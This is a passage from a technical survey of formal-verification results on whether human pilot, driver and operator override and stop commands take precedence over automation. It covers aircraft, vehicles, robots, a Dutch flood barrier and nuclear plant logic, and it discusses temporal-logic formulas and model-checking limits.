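An earlier Rockwell specification of flight guidance modes did include the autopilot's state. Naydich and Nowakowski (1998), in *Flight Guidance System Validation using SPIN*, checked it for NASA with Spin, the same model checker that Humphrey and Muñoz applied to drone software. The specification listed twelve invariants, which are conditions that must hold at all times. Two of them concern the go-around mode, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. Whenever lateral or vertical guidance is in that mode, the autopilot must be disengaged:

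□(go-around → ¬ap)

Naydich and Nowakowski reported no violation of these two, but they couldn't prove them. The specification had about 30 inputs, some with thousands of possible values, and even after the researchers simplified or removed 12 of the inputs, there were too many states to check exhaustively. So they instead used a shortcut in which Spin gives each state a code number and stores only the numbers. If two states share a number, Spin treats the later one as already visited and may miss an error beyond it. Repeating the search with 32 different numbering schemes covers more of the states but can't show that there are no errors.

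The search did find violations of two other invariants, and in one of them the automation undoes a pilot's command. The airplane is changing altitude with a function called altitude select armed, or waiting to level off at the preselected altitude. The pilot presses the altitude switch to hold the present altitude just as the automatic capture begins. The specification computes the consequences in a chain of internal steps that take no time in flight.

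| Internal step | Altitude select function | Active vertical mode | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Armed | Flight level change | |
| 1 | Capturing | Altitude hold | The capture begins, and the pilot presses the switch. |
| 2 | Cleared | Altitude select | Altitude hold clears the function, while the capture changes the mode. |
| 3 | Armed | Altitude select | The airplane is no longer in altitude hold, so the function arms itself again. |

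The pilot's selection lasts for one internal step. The airplane ends up in altitude select mode while the altitude select function is only armed, which violates the invariant. The effect on the flight path might be small if the capture begins close to the preselected altitude, but the pilot has pressed a working switch and not received the mode it selects.

The researchers had assumed that two inputs never change at the same time, but this did not prevent the problem because the capture event comes from inside the system. They saw no obvious fix and left the matter to the specification's developers. They also suggested trying symbolic model checkers, which handle large sets of states at once instead of one by one. Miller and colleagues used one such tool, NuSMV, to search their own model exhaustively. They also ranked events so that only one of two interfering events takes effect in a step,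 which directly addresses this kind of conflict.

### A co-pilot that has to ask

Both of these studies treated the pilot as a source of switch presses. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) models the pilot as a component with its own obligations. The researchers designed an automated co-pilot for urban air taxis and tested it on a simulated AW609, a tilt-rotor aircraft. The co-pilot followed rules they wrote in Soar, a framework for building agents. The human was the pilot in command and had the final say.

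In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The co-pilot compares it with the positions from a laser scanner and motion sensors, detects the difference and alerts the pilot. The pilot either agrees that the GPS is unreliable or disagrees.

The researchers modeled the team in AGREE, a tool that gives each component a contract. The contract specifies what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. AGREE then uses a model checker to determine whether the contracts together imply a property of the whole system. The co-pilot's contract for choosing the sensor has three cases:

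- If there was no other sensor to recommend, it keeps the current sensor.
- If there was one, and the pilot agrees that the current sensor is unreliable, it changes to the recommended sensor.
- In every other case, it keeps the current sensor.

The team proved that if the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the sensor does not change. With *disagree* true when the pilot rejects the warning about the current sensor, this is a precedence property:

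□(disagree → sensor = previous sensor)

The proof is easy to follow by hand. The co-pilot changes sensors only if the pilot agrees, so when the pilot disagrees, one of the two cases that keep the current sensor must apply.

The pilot's contract is more demanding. It requires the pilot to answer "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor in a given step if and only if the co-pilot reported that sensor as unreliable in the step before. The pilot therefore always answers on time, but cannot object to a sensor that the co-pilot considers reliable. Under this contract, the pilot can override only by vetoing a proposed change.

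The pilot's veto holds whether or not the pilot meets this contract, because the co-pilot also keeps the current sensor if the pilot says nothing. Another proved property holds only if the pilot answers every warning on time. It allows an unreliable sensor to be in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a step earlier. If a busy pilot ignores the warning, the aircraft can keep using a bad sensor when a good one is available, which breaks the property. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work, and they acknowledge that one can't really place requirements on a human.

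These contracts apply to an architecture model. The team also translated the co-pilot's actual rules into the language of nuXmv, an extension of NuSMV, and verified that the program does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. This is closer to verifying software, though the software is for a simulator, not an aircraft in service. The verified property also matches the contract only loosely, because the program does not represent a recommended sensor.

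Some of the errors they found concern the pilot's commands. The co-pilot program lacked a rule for the pilot's agree-or-disagree answer, because a separate interface program was handling it. The co-pilot program also failed to respond to the pilot's selection after an aborted landing. It did not check that the sensor it proposed was reliable, although the contract required this, so a pilot could have agreed to a change for the worse. In the translated model, one variable had the wrong type, so properties passed that should have failed. The researchers corrected this, but it shows that even a long list of successful proofs needs checking.

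The nuXmv proofs also relied on assumptions about how the aircraft and its sensors behave. Without them, the checker produced counterexamples such as an aircraft that stayed at zero altitude on full throttle, or a sensor that failed and then recovered before the co-pilot had diagnosed it. The aircraft stuck on the ground looks like an artifact of the model, but a GPS receiver moving between tall buildings could easily fail and recover that quickly, so an assumption that excludes this may exclude real flights.

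### Canceling an automatic rescue

In collision avoidance, the automation overrides the pilot rather than the reverse. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) begins with a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. In runtime assurance, a simple verified monitor replaces the commands of an untrusted controller, in this case the pilot, when safety requires it.

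The 2021 version of the article lists sample requirements for such a system. One is that it shall start an automatic recovery when the predicted recovery path, with a safety margin, meets the terrain. Another is that it shall end the recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. If *ground* is true when the predicted path meets the terrain, a literal reading of the requirement to start the recovery is:

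□(ground → out = recovery)

But the F-16's cancel switch needs □(cancel → out = the pilot's command). If the pilot presses cancel while *ground* is true and is steering differently from the recovery maneuver, no system can satisfy both formulas. Each one looks reasonable alone, so an engineer who verified them against separate models might not notice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a check in AGREE, called realizability analysis, that looks for conflicts among the requirements on one component. The F-16's own ranking, with the cancel switch first, resolves the conflict:

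□((ground ∧ ¬cancel) → out = recovery)

Such a check works only if the engineers formalize both rules. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) includes requirements for a ground-collision system with four modes, from standby to automatic recovery. These requirements leave the pilot's override capabilities and the priorities between modes to a pilot procedure and a design description. A proof that covered only these requirements could succeed without showing whether the pilot can cancel a recovery.

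Hobbs extended the aircraft work to spacecraft in her doctoral research. According to the abstract in Georgia Tech's *Phd Defense by Kerianne Hobbs* (2020), she studied the type of system used on the F-16 to find design elements that aircraft and spacecraft share. She then wrote formal requirements for a conceptual spacecraft that maneuvers close to another object, drawing on the spacecraft guidance literature and a structured hazard assessment. She analyzed these requirements, rather than flight software, with model checking and with compositional reasoning, which derives properties of a whole system from those of its parts, as AGREE does.

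Her requirement templates extend the usual design of monitor, main controller and backup controller to include human interaction, system faults and safety interlocks. An interlock is a condition that blocks an action. For example, it might stop an avoidance maneuver from firing the thrusters while the spacecraft is docked. In a design like this, the rule for human commands depends partly on who controls the interlock. Let *danger* be true when the monitor detects a coming collision and *lock* be true while the interlock is on. A typical pair of requirements would be:

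□((danger ∧ ¬lock) → out = backup)

□(lock → out ≠ backup)

The two formulas give an operator precedence over the collision avoidance if the operator can set *lock* at any time, but no authority over the backup if only a docking sensor can set it. An engineer who wants to prove human precedence therefore has to formalize the human interface together with the interlock.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a newer project that combines several satellites under trained controllers with runtime assurance and an interface for a human supervisor. The supervisor's scripted commands override the automation by design, but the project's main results are analyses of the trained controllers and the runtime assurance algorithms, not proofs that the supervisor's commands take precedence.

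### An override that the proof takes for granted

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues verified many properties of a controller for an aircraft without a pilot on board, but not the human override, which one might expect to be verified first. They wrote a program called the Executive, which decides when a simulated aircraft taxis, takes off, cruises, avoids other traffic and lands. Its plans are explicit rules about the program's beliefs and goals, such as the belief that the aircraft is at a certain altitude. This makes its decisions easier to explain and check.

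The researchers formalized 23 properties. Fifteen came from interviews with experts about good airmanship, and the others from the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules that pilots follow. For one of the rules involving distances, they built a more detailed model of the airspace and verified that the Executive always keeps at least 500 feet from an intruding aircraft. One requirement was false for a version of the Executive, so they traced the error, corrected the program and verified it again. They verified the decision-making program itself, running in a virtual aircraft, so the study got closer to executable code than the work on flight guidance requirements did.

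The proofs don't cover the remote pilot. Webster and colleagues assume that autonomous systems on unmanned aircraft always have a "pilot override" function that lets a remote pilot take control at any point. Limiting a study of automated decisions this way is reasonable, but it assumes the whole precedence property. They also note that remote pilots have to cope with delayed and lost communications, and suggest that the automation could keep to the flight plan for a few seconds while the link recovers. The pilot can't take control during those seconds, so "at any point" can hold only while the link works.

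Anyone adding the override to the model would have to decide whether the pilot's command goes through the Executive. The Executive polls its subsystems in turn, such as the air traffic control radio and the sensor that detects other aircraft, so that they don't overwhelm it with information. If the command went through the Executive, it would have to wait its turn, and a proof of bounded response would need a limit on the length of a polling round. If the command went to a separate arbiter instead, it would not have to wait, but the existing proofs would not cover the arbiter. The existing proofs would also stop applying once the pilot took over, because the 500-foot separation is a property of the Executive's decisions, and a remote pilot who overrides them can fly closer.

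## What has been proved about drivers' and stop commands in cars and robots?

Webster and colleagues assumed that a remote pilot could take over their aircraft, but did not model the takeover. Engineers did model a remote override for Alice, a driverless van that a team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) built from a Ford E350. Alice entered the 2007 Urban Challenge, where driverless vehicles had to navigate streets with live traffic. The organizer, the US defense research agency DARPA, could remotely pause, restart or disable the van. Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, checked whether Alice's software gave these commands precedence, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues summarize the work in their survey.

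### Alice's remote stop

About 25 programs ran at the same time on Alice's 25 processors. The arbiter was a program called Gcdrive. It took throttle, brake and gear commands from the automation, and three commands from DARPA:

- Pause: bring the van quickly and safely to a stop.
- Run: start driving again.
- Disable: stop, and stay stopped even if a run command follows.

Gcdrive is always in one of five main states. In Running, it passes on the automation's acceleration command. In the other four, Paused, Resuming, Shifting and Disabled, it commands full braking. Resuming is a five-second wait after a run command, and Shifting is a gear change. While the van is paused, Gcdrive still accepts steering commands, presumably so the van can stay in its lane as it slows down.

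Wongpiromsarn modeled Gcdrive in Spin and treated the commands from both sides as free inputs, so the proof does not depend on how Alice plans its route.

Spin checked seven properties. In the formulas below, *pause*, *run* and *disable* are each true while the command of that name is DARPA's latest, and *brake* is true while Gcdrive commands full braking. *Timer* counts the seconds since the latest run command and stops at five.

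| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| After a disable command, the van ends up disabled and braking for good. | □(disable → ◇□(Disabled ∧ brake)) |
| After a pause command, the van pauses, unless it is disabled. | □((pause ∧ ¬Disabled) → ◇Paused) |
| After a run command, the van runs or prepares to, unless it is disabled or another command arrives. | □((run ∧ ¬Disabled) → ◇(Running ∨ Resuming ∨ ¬run)) |
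| Resuming ends in running, unless DARPA intervenes. | □(Resuming → ◇(Running ∨ pause ∨ disable)) |
| Only a disable command disables the van. | (¬Disabled U disable) ∨ □¬Disabled |
| The van brakes in every state except Running, and a disabled van is out of gear. | □(¬Running → brake) ∧ □(Disabled → gear = 0) |
| The van runs only when five seconds have passed since the latest run command. | □(Running → timer ≥ 5) |

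The proof does not cover whether the van responds within a bounded time, because the formulas for disable and pause set no deadline and the model does not include the van's speed or braking distance.

The disable command has persistence, since its formula requires the van to stay disabled forever. The pause command is less well covered. Imagine a faulty Gcdrive that keeps switching between Paused and Running while a pause command is in force. It returns to Paused again and again, it brakes whenever it is not in Running, and its timer still reads five from an earlier run command. This program satisfies all seven formulas, although the van keeps driving off by itself. Ruling it out takes one more formula:

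□((Paused ∧ pause) → ○(Paused ∨ ¬pause))

Alice's real state machine also satisfies this, because only a run or disable command leads out of Paused. That is clear from the design but not from the list of verified properties.

### A pause command that disappeared

Spin found that an early version of Gcdrive violated the requirements. In the counterexample, DARPA sent a command and Gcdrive's state did not change as it should have. The early version read only the latest stop command at the start of each cycle and kept no record of any others. If a pause command arrived in the middle of a cycle and a run command followed immediately, Gcdrive would read only the run command at the start of the next cycle, and Alice would drive on without pausing.

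The team changed the software so that it stores every stop command in a queue and processes the commands one by one. Given the same two commands, Alice now brakes for the pause and waits the five seconds before driving on.

The model passed all seven checks under three conditions:

- Gcdrive's decision component runs at least once for each stop command.
- The component reads the command at the start of a cycle and uses that value for the whole cycle.
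- "All the estop commands are eventually received."

Wongpiromsarn describes all three as necessary, and reports that the team had not realized the first two until they ran the model checker. The queue is meant to make the first one true in the van, but the published Spin model has no queue. The model holds back each new stop command until the decision component has processed the previous one. The proof therefore covers an idealized version of the repair, and does not cover a queue that fills up or reorders commands.

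A queue inside Gcdrive cannot guarantee that commands reach Gcdrive. The model uses a single variable for the command that DARPA sends and the command that Gcdrive receives, so no command can be lost in the model. If a real radio link drops the pause command, Gcdrive keeps driving without violating any of its requirements. A separate proof in the thesis, about whether Alice's programs agree on which gear the van is in, also assumes that messages inside the van are not lost.

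Other researchers have modeled a network in which the assumption is false. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) describes message passing in the newer version of the ROS robot framework. For one arrangement of senders and receivers, the model checker UPPAAL refuted the property "A message is never lost". The path from a control to the actuator also matters when the person is in the vehicle, as in the investigations of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars.

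At the competition's qualifying event, Alice got stuck at a sharp turn and stuttered in the middle of an intersection. The van kept straying from its planned path because its controller limited the steering rate at low speed. The obstacle-avoidance program then slowed the van, which tightened the steering limit further. Thousands of hours of simulation and over 300 miles of field tests had not revealed this problem. A proof about Gcdrive's stop logic could not have revealed it either, because it arose from how several other programs interacted.

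### BMW's backup systems

Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, checked a larger arbiter in a BMW control system that drives while the driver looks away. If a part fails, the automation cannot just switch off, because the driver may need many seconds to take over. The design therefore has a primary control system and a backup. Its arbitration logic chooses between a normal mode and three fallback modes, depending on what has failed.

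The model had about 1,500 lines and 38 formulas. The researchers defined 42 failure states, which covered the control units, their power supplies and the connections between them. They wanted to show that the logic selects the right mode in time after any single failure or any pair of failures. The order within a pair matters because the right fallback can depend on which part failed first, so checking every case requires 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 runs of the model checker NuSMV.

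An exhaustive search of this model was impractical because some combinations used up the computer's memory and others ran for hours until the researchers stopped them. They switched to a bounded search, which looks for violations only within a fixed number of steps. They chose 70 steps, each a 10-millisecond control cycle, so every run covers the first 0.7 seconds of operation. With this limit, a machine with 40 processor cores verified all 1,806 cases in about 30 hours.

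A bounded search is weaker than a full proof because an error may take more steps to appear than the search covers. For example, if an 8-bit cycle counter overflowed after 256 cycles and selected the wrong mode, a search of 70 steps would find no violation. For a safety property, the search is a full proof only if its bound is large enough to cover every reachable state, and calculating that bound can be as hard as the original problem. The algebraic proof for the stop-dominant latch needs no such bound because it covers a cycle starting from any state.

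Fritzsch and colleagues thought 70 steps would be enough because their modeled car reaches its normal mode after 15 steps and, after a failure, should settle into a new mode within a set number of steps. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the system behaves roughly as designed. The model also lets each failure occur only once per run, which excludes a loose connector that fails, recovers and fails again. All the control units in the model compute in lockstep, whereas in a real car they run at slightly different times. The researchers acknowledge that this simplification can hide errors.

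Even a full proof of these formulas would not establish that the driver takes precedence, because the arbiter chooses between operating modes and backup systems, not between the driver and the automation. One formula, for instance, requires that two of the modes never both become active during the same automated drive. Proving driver precedence would require a model with inputs for the pedals and steering wheel, and a formula connecting those inputs to the actuators.

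A study of lane-change software at the company Zenuity comes closer to checking whether a car carries out a request. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) checked the requirement that a car always changes lanes toward the side it has indicated. The model had about 1.5 million reachable states, and one of their tools found a violation in under a second. The car could signal right, check for traffic on the right and then move left. The requests in this study come from an automatic planner, but a similar check could show whether a car moves to the side a driver chose with the turn signal.

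### A driver who overrides into danger

In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) included the driver in their model and found that an override could itself make the vehicle unsafe. They modeled a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front. The driver tires over time and on difficult terrain, and then reacts more slowly and needs a larger gap. They took some of the figures from published experiments. Where no experiment showed how two factors combine, they used the model checker to try several formulas.

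They checked two properties. The vehicle should always keep the desired gap, and using the cruise control should not make the driver more tired. The results depended on what the driver could do:

- With the cruise control always on and the route left open, the second property failed. The gap had to grow as the driver tired, so the vehicle slowed down. The journey then took longer, which tired the driver further.
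- When the driver could override the cruise control at any time, the vehicle did not always keep the desired gap. In one counterexample, the driver took over, sped up and came too close to the vehicle in front.
- With the cruise control always on and a fixed route, both properties held.

The override in the second case worked correctly. Let *override* be true while the driver is in control. Then □(override → out = the driver's command) can hold in the counterexample while □(gap ≥ safe gap) fails. No controller can guarantee both properties if the driver can give any command, since the driver can always accelerate toward the vehicle ahead. A designer has to either restrict the driver in some states, as UN Regulation 157 allows when a collision is imminent, or guarantee a safe gap only while the automation is driving.

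Shaikh and Krishnan suggest that the problem is hard to avoid without modeling speed or proximity alerts. An alert would leave the driver in charge, but the gap would be safe only if the driver responded. The driver never overrides in the case that passed, so a precedence property would be vacuously true there.

This search was also bounded, typically to 100 passes through the control loop, so a longer run with the fixed route might still contain a violation. The counterexample is valid for the model regardless of that bound. It may not match a real vehicle, though, because manufacturers keep most of their system models secret and the researchers had to build theirs from published descriptions.

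### A verified stop in ROS

Few published proofs about robots concern human commands. Researchers have verified arbiters for robots, but the command that takes precedence usually comes from a sensor or another program.

*ROSY* (2019) presents a language for teaching robot programming and includes a simple multiplexer that, like twist_mux, chooses between commands by fixed priority. After each high-priority command, the multiplexer ignores low-priority commands for a set number of seconds, so it has the same problem with persistence.

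Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, verified the logic of a similar arbiter for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. A small program sits between the navigation software and the motors. Normally it forwards every velocity command, but after a stop request it replaces them with zero. The researchers modeled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which automatically proved two properties:

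□(stop → out = 0)

□(¬stop → out = the navigation command)

The first is same-cycle precedence, and the second is that the arbiter does not interfere at other times. Both follow directly from the program, which is mainly a choice between these two cases.

Here, the stop request comes from a safety program that reacts when an obstacle is within five centimeters. But *stop* is a free input in the Dafny model, so the same proof would apply if a person sent the request by pressing a button. This proof is therefore one of the closest results to a verified ROS multiplexer for human stop commands.

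In the model, a stop request only sets a flag, and the arbiter sends the zero command only when the next navigation command arrives. If the navigation software sends "forward" and then crashes, the modeled arbiter never sends the zero command. The robot would stop only if its motor controller had its own timeout, or if the real program did more than the model.

It is also unclear how the stop is released. Benjumea and colleagues write that the robot resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model the stop lasts until a message explicitly cancels it. The model's behavior is safer for a stop button, but the proof does not show which behavior the robot has. The running program is written in Python, and the message passing in ROS is unverified.

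The researchers separately checked the safety program that issues the request. The written requirement is that the robot stop immediately, but their model checker could not express "next", so they verified that whenever the program has recorded that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. This property sets no deadline and doesn't establish that the wheels have actually stopped. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped each time the researchers moved an obstacle into its path. They warn that stopping is not always safe, since the robot may stop beside a hazard.

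### An operator whom the robot ignores

One recent proof for a nuclear inspection robot does concern human commands, but it gives the automation precedence. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, modeled a safety program that receives commands from the operator and the navigation software. It has three modes:

- Patrol: the robot drives at full speed, and the program accepts the operator's commands.
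- Caution: radiation has passed a first threshold, and the robot continues its route slowly.
- Emergency Retrieval: radiation has passed a second threshold, and the robot halts until somebody recovers it.

The researchers used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to verify that the probability of an operator's command taking effect outside Patrol is zero. In the notation used so far, that is roughly:

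□(¬Patrol → ¬operator command accepted)

They block these commands to prevent unsafe overrides, such as an operator speeding up in a radioactive area, but the rule also blocks helpful commands. In Caution, the program ignores all speed requests, including a request for zero speed, so the operator would need a separate command to stop the robot. A program that always accepted a stop and blocked only riskier commands would give the same protection against speeding.

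The rule is harder to justify in Emergency Retrieval. The robot has halted because the radiation is dangerously high, and it stays there even if the operator can see a clear way out. Abeywickrama and colleagues call this mode an "immediate withdrawal" when they discuss the regulators' expectations, but the robot in their model doesn't withdraw. Ignoring the operator for a while might make sense if the robot were withdrawing automatically, but there is less reason to do so while it stands still in strong radiation, unless moving would be more dangerous.

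### Stops around people

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger when a person comes too close. The rules for restarting vary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot control, explains that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lets a robot resume automatically after a monitored stop under defined conditions, which might include the person having left. For that kind of stop, it would be wrong to require a proof that the robot never resumes on its own.

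*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a stricter design. The robot must stop if something breaks a light curtain or a person presses the emergency stop, and it must stay stopped until the operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop at the control panel. A timer also stops the robot if communication fails. These are requirements for persistence and no self-resumption, but the paper supports them with the safety ratings used in certification, not with a formal proof of the formulas.

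Proving bounded response would be especially hard for this robot. A factory machine can often stop when a switch cuts its power, but a humanoid without power may fall on someone. The design therefore defines the safe state as standing still in balance. The software that keeps the robot upright must keep working during the stop, so a proof that the robot stops safely would have to cover that software as well as the button and the arbiter.

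Formal studies of workspaces shared by people and robots mostly verify that risk stays within set limits. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2017) models a cell where a person and a robot arm prepare parts for machining. The person can make mistakes, such as repeating a step, starting too early or standing in the wrong place. The tool assigns each hazard a risk of 0, 1 or 2. The property requires that a risk of 2 occur only when a protective measure is active, and that the risk fall below 2 at the next step.

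The tool found a run in which the operator repeated a step and the risk to the person's arm stayed at 2 for two steps, even though the robot was already limiting its force, so the researchers limited its speed too. They searched only runs of up to 30 steps, and they capped the number of mistakes in a run to keep the model manageable.

Their model includes a "hold" state for actions that the operator has asked to suspend. But the verified property does not require the robot to go on hold when asked, so a robot that ignored the request could satisfy the property as long as the risk stayed low. A precedence proof would need another formula requiring the robot to go on hold whenever the operator requests it.

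## What has been proved about operators' commands in industrial plants?

Compared with the robot studies, proofs about industrial plants more often check that an operator's command has its effect. Most plants run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are convenient to model because they repeat one simple cycle. Fernández Adiego, Darvas and colleagues (2015), in *Applying model checking to industrial-sized PLC programs*, describe its three steps:

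1. Read: the controller copies the state of the buttons and sensors into its memory.
2. Compute: it runs its program on that copy.
3. Write: it sends the results to the motors, valves and lights.

The program can't detect a change in a button until the next read, so if an operator presses and releases a button between two reads, the press has no effect unless another component stores it. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report in *Applying model checking to highly-configurable safety critical software* that the controllers guarding the access zones of one accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, run their safety logic every 300 milliseconds. A quick tap can be shorter than that. Two events between the same two reads also register as simultaneous, so coincidences are more likely in a PLC than they sound.

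The controller writes its outputs only at the end of a cycle, so a variable can briefly hold the wrong value without effect if a later line of the program corrects it. Fernández Adiego and colleagues therefore check their formulas only at the end of each cycle, and "next" means the end of the next cycle.

### A flood barrier that stops on command

The Princess Marijke complex in the Netherlands connects the Rhine to the canal that leads to Amsterdam. Ships normally pass through its open flood barrier. When the river is high, the operator closes the barrier and ships use the two locks instead. In *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke*, Groote and Volk (2025) modeled a controller for the complex in mCRL2, a modeling language with its own model checker. The model is 374 lines long and has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ states. They verified 53 requirements on it, each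 taking between 4 minutes and 31 hours.

The operator can open, close and stop the barrier, the lock gates and the paddles that let water in and out of the locks, and can set the traffic lights. The barrier and each lock also have an emergency button. The controller mainly checks whether a command is safe to carry out and does no planning, so the conflicts are between the operator and the interlocks. For example, the controller ignores a command to open a pair of lock gates while the water levels on the two sides differ.

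A command to stop the barrier has no such conditions. Groote and Volk wrote their requirements in the modal mu-calculus, a notation that can express more than the four temporal operators. The part of the stop requirement that concerns the motor is, in slightly simplified form:

[any steps · stop command] μY.([any step except motor stop]Y ∧ ⟨any step⟩true)

The first bracket means "after every sequence of steps that ends with the stop command". The μY part means that every possible continuation reaches a motor stop after finitely many steps, and that the controller never gets stuck before then. Together, they mean that whatever has happened before, once the operator tells the barrier to stop, the controller will eventually tell the barrier's motor to stop. The requirement also includes the same condition for turning each of the barrier's four traffic lights red. In the earlier notation, the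 motor part is the response pattern □(stop → ◇motor stop).

The formula has no deadline. In the model, the controller turns the four lights red one after another and then stops the motor, with no other step in between. After someone presses the emergency button, the controller stops the motor first and then turns the lights red. Both orders satisfy the formula, so an engineer who cares about the delay would have to check the order separately.

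A controller that stopped the motor and restarted it a moment later would also satisfy this formula. Groote and Volk exclude such a controller with what they call causality requirements. These allow the controller to give an instruction only if there was a command for it. After an ordinary stop command, the controller can't give the instruction to open the barrier until it receives a new open command, and the same holds for closing. This amounts to no self-resumption if the new command comes from a person, but the model also allows commands from "an external source".

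The emergency button has persistence. The requirement is that no run of the model contains an emergency followed by an instruction to open or close the barrier, unless somebody ended the emergency in between:

[any steps · emergency on · any steps except emergency off · (open or close)] false

The requirements cover what may happen after an emergency less well for the barrier than for the lock gates. A gate needs a new command after every instruction to its motor, including an emergency stop, but a command to the barrier is cancelled only by another ordinary command. If the operator's last ordinary command was "open", a faulty controller could resume opening the barrier by itself as soon as the operator ends the emergency, and it would violate neither the causality requirement nor the emergency requirement. Groote and Volk's own model does not have this fault, because it starts a motor only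 in direct response to a command.

Stopping a flood barrier is not always safe, because a half-open barrier lets the river through. Groote and Volk therefore also verified that the barrier can always be closed. From any state, the operator can set the lights to red, end the emergency and give the close command, and the controller will then command the barrier to close, whatever values the sensors report. This property requires that a suitable run exists from every state and leaves it to the operator whether that run happens, whereas the response pattern describes what happens on every run.

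For the same reason, the controller checks that the traffic lights actually show red before it opens the barrier, but before closing it checks only that it has sent the command to turn them red. Otherwise a single broken bulb could prevent the operator from closing the barrier and cause a flood.

The model is not the software that runs the real complex. Groote and Volk worked mainly from public information and avoided detailed discussions with the experts who operate the locks, so as not to publish anything confidential. In some places they had to choose the right behavior themselves. For example, the Dutch standard for bridges and locks requires the traffic lights to turn red when an emergency starts, but it was unclear whether the operator may turn them green again before the emergency ends. The experts they asked replied only that the question was interesting and relevant. The model allows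 the operator to do this, although Groote and Volk think it feels unnatural.

### The requirement that was missing

Groote and Volk took most of their requirements from a 2019 project by Reijnen and colleagues, who had automatically generated a controller for the same complex. That project's list lacked the requirement that the barrier cannot move in emergency mode, so the controller could start the barrier's motors during an emergency. The developers did not notice this in their simulations and learned of it only when Groote and Volk told them.

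The generated controller comes from supervisory control synthesis, a method Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s. An engineer supplies a list of requirements and a model of the uncontrolled plant. An algorithm then computes a supervisor, which determines at each moment which events may happen. The supervisor can disable controllable events, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a change in a sensor or an operator pressing a button.

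This restriction has an exact form. Let K be the set of event sequences that the supervisor permits. If s is in K, and an uncontrollable event u can follow s in the plant, then s followed by u must also be in K. The supervisor therefore can't meet its requirements by preventing the operator from pressing the button. The algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states:

1. Delete every state that violates a requirement.
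2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state from which the plant can no longer complete its task.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then disable every controllable event that leads to a deleted state.

Because the result permits everything that the requirements allow, the wording of the requirements is very important. Take a barrier with four states, in which the motor is on or off and the emergency is on or off. Suppose the engineer requires that the motor never be on during an emergency. The algorithm deletes the state in which both are on. But the operator can press the emergency button whenever the motor is running, which would lead to the deleted state, so the algorithm also deletes the state in which the motor runs without an emergency. The supervisor then never lets the motor start, and the barrier never moves.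 If the task requires the barrier to move, no supervisor exists.

The engineer can instead require that the motor not *start* during an emergency. All four states then remain, the barrier can move, and the supervisor disables the start event while the emergency is on. However, the motor may already be running when the operator presses the button. In the basic theory, a supervisor can disable events but not force them, so it allows the motor to switch off but does not make it do so. The engineer has to show separately that the software switches the motor off, and how quickly.

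If the engineer also forgets this second requirement, the supervisor lets the motor start during an emergency because no requirement forbids it. This kind of omission caused the fault in the generated Marijke controller. Making the button press uncontrollable guarantees that the operator can press the button in every state, but only a requirement can give the press an effect. The uncontrollable press plays the same role as a free input in model checking.

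A model checker with the same incomplete list of requirements would not have caught the fault either. Synthesis rules out many programming mistakes, such as choosing a start-dominant latch, as long as somebody has written down the requirement that the mistake would violate. Groote and Volk recommend that independent teams write the requirements, and admit it is hard to be sure their own 53 are complete.

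### Stop logic in nuclear plants

The Finnish research center VTT has used model checking on the instrumentation and control (I&C) logic of nuclear power plants since 2008. In *Model-checking I&C logics*, Pakonen (2021) reports 66 confirmed design issues by 2020, from the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the renewal of the two Loviisa reactors and the plans for Hanhikivi 1. The work on Olkiluoto 3 covered the protection system, the priority system that controls the actuators, and how the two work together.

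| Feature of the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A system could act when it should not | 22 | 33% |
| It depends on exact timing, down to milliseconds | 20 | 30% |
| Improper or badly timed operator behavior is a primary cause | 18 | 27% |
| It arises from several systems interacting | 8 | 12% |
| An output freezes permanently | 5 | 8% |

The issues' consequences ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function, though many of the scenarios were unlikely. Some of the issues led to design changes. The figures cover only the functions VTT checked, so they don't show how common such faults are in nuclear plants. But the logic had often been through other checks first, which suggests that ordinary testing misses faults of this kind. Model checking has become standard practice in the Finnish nuclear industry.

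The large share of operator-related issues partly reflects the method, because a model checker will try any sequence of switch presses, including ones that a trained operator would hardly make. Pakonen, in *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, describes 22 simplified cases from industrial projects, mostly nuclear ones, and labels 14 of them "operator action". One case is a fault in stop logic. A memory called ACTIVE should switch off when the input ON switches off:

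□((ON ∧ ○¬ON) → ○¬ACTIVE)
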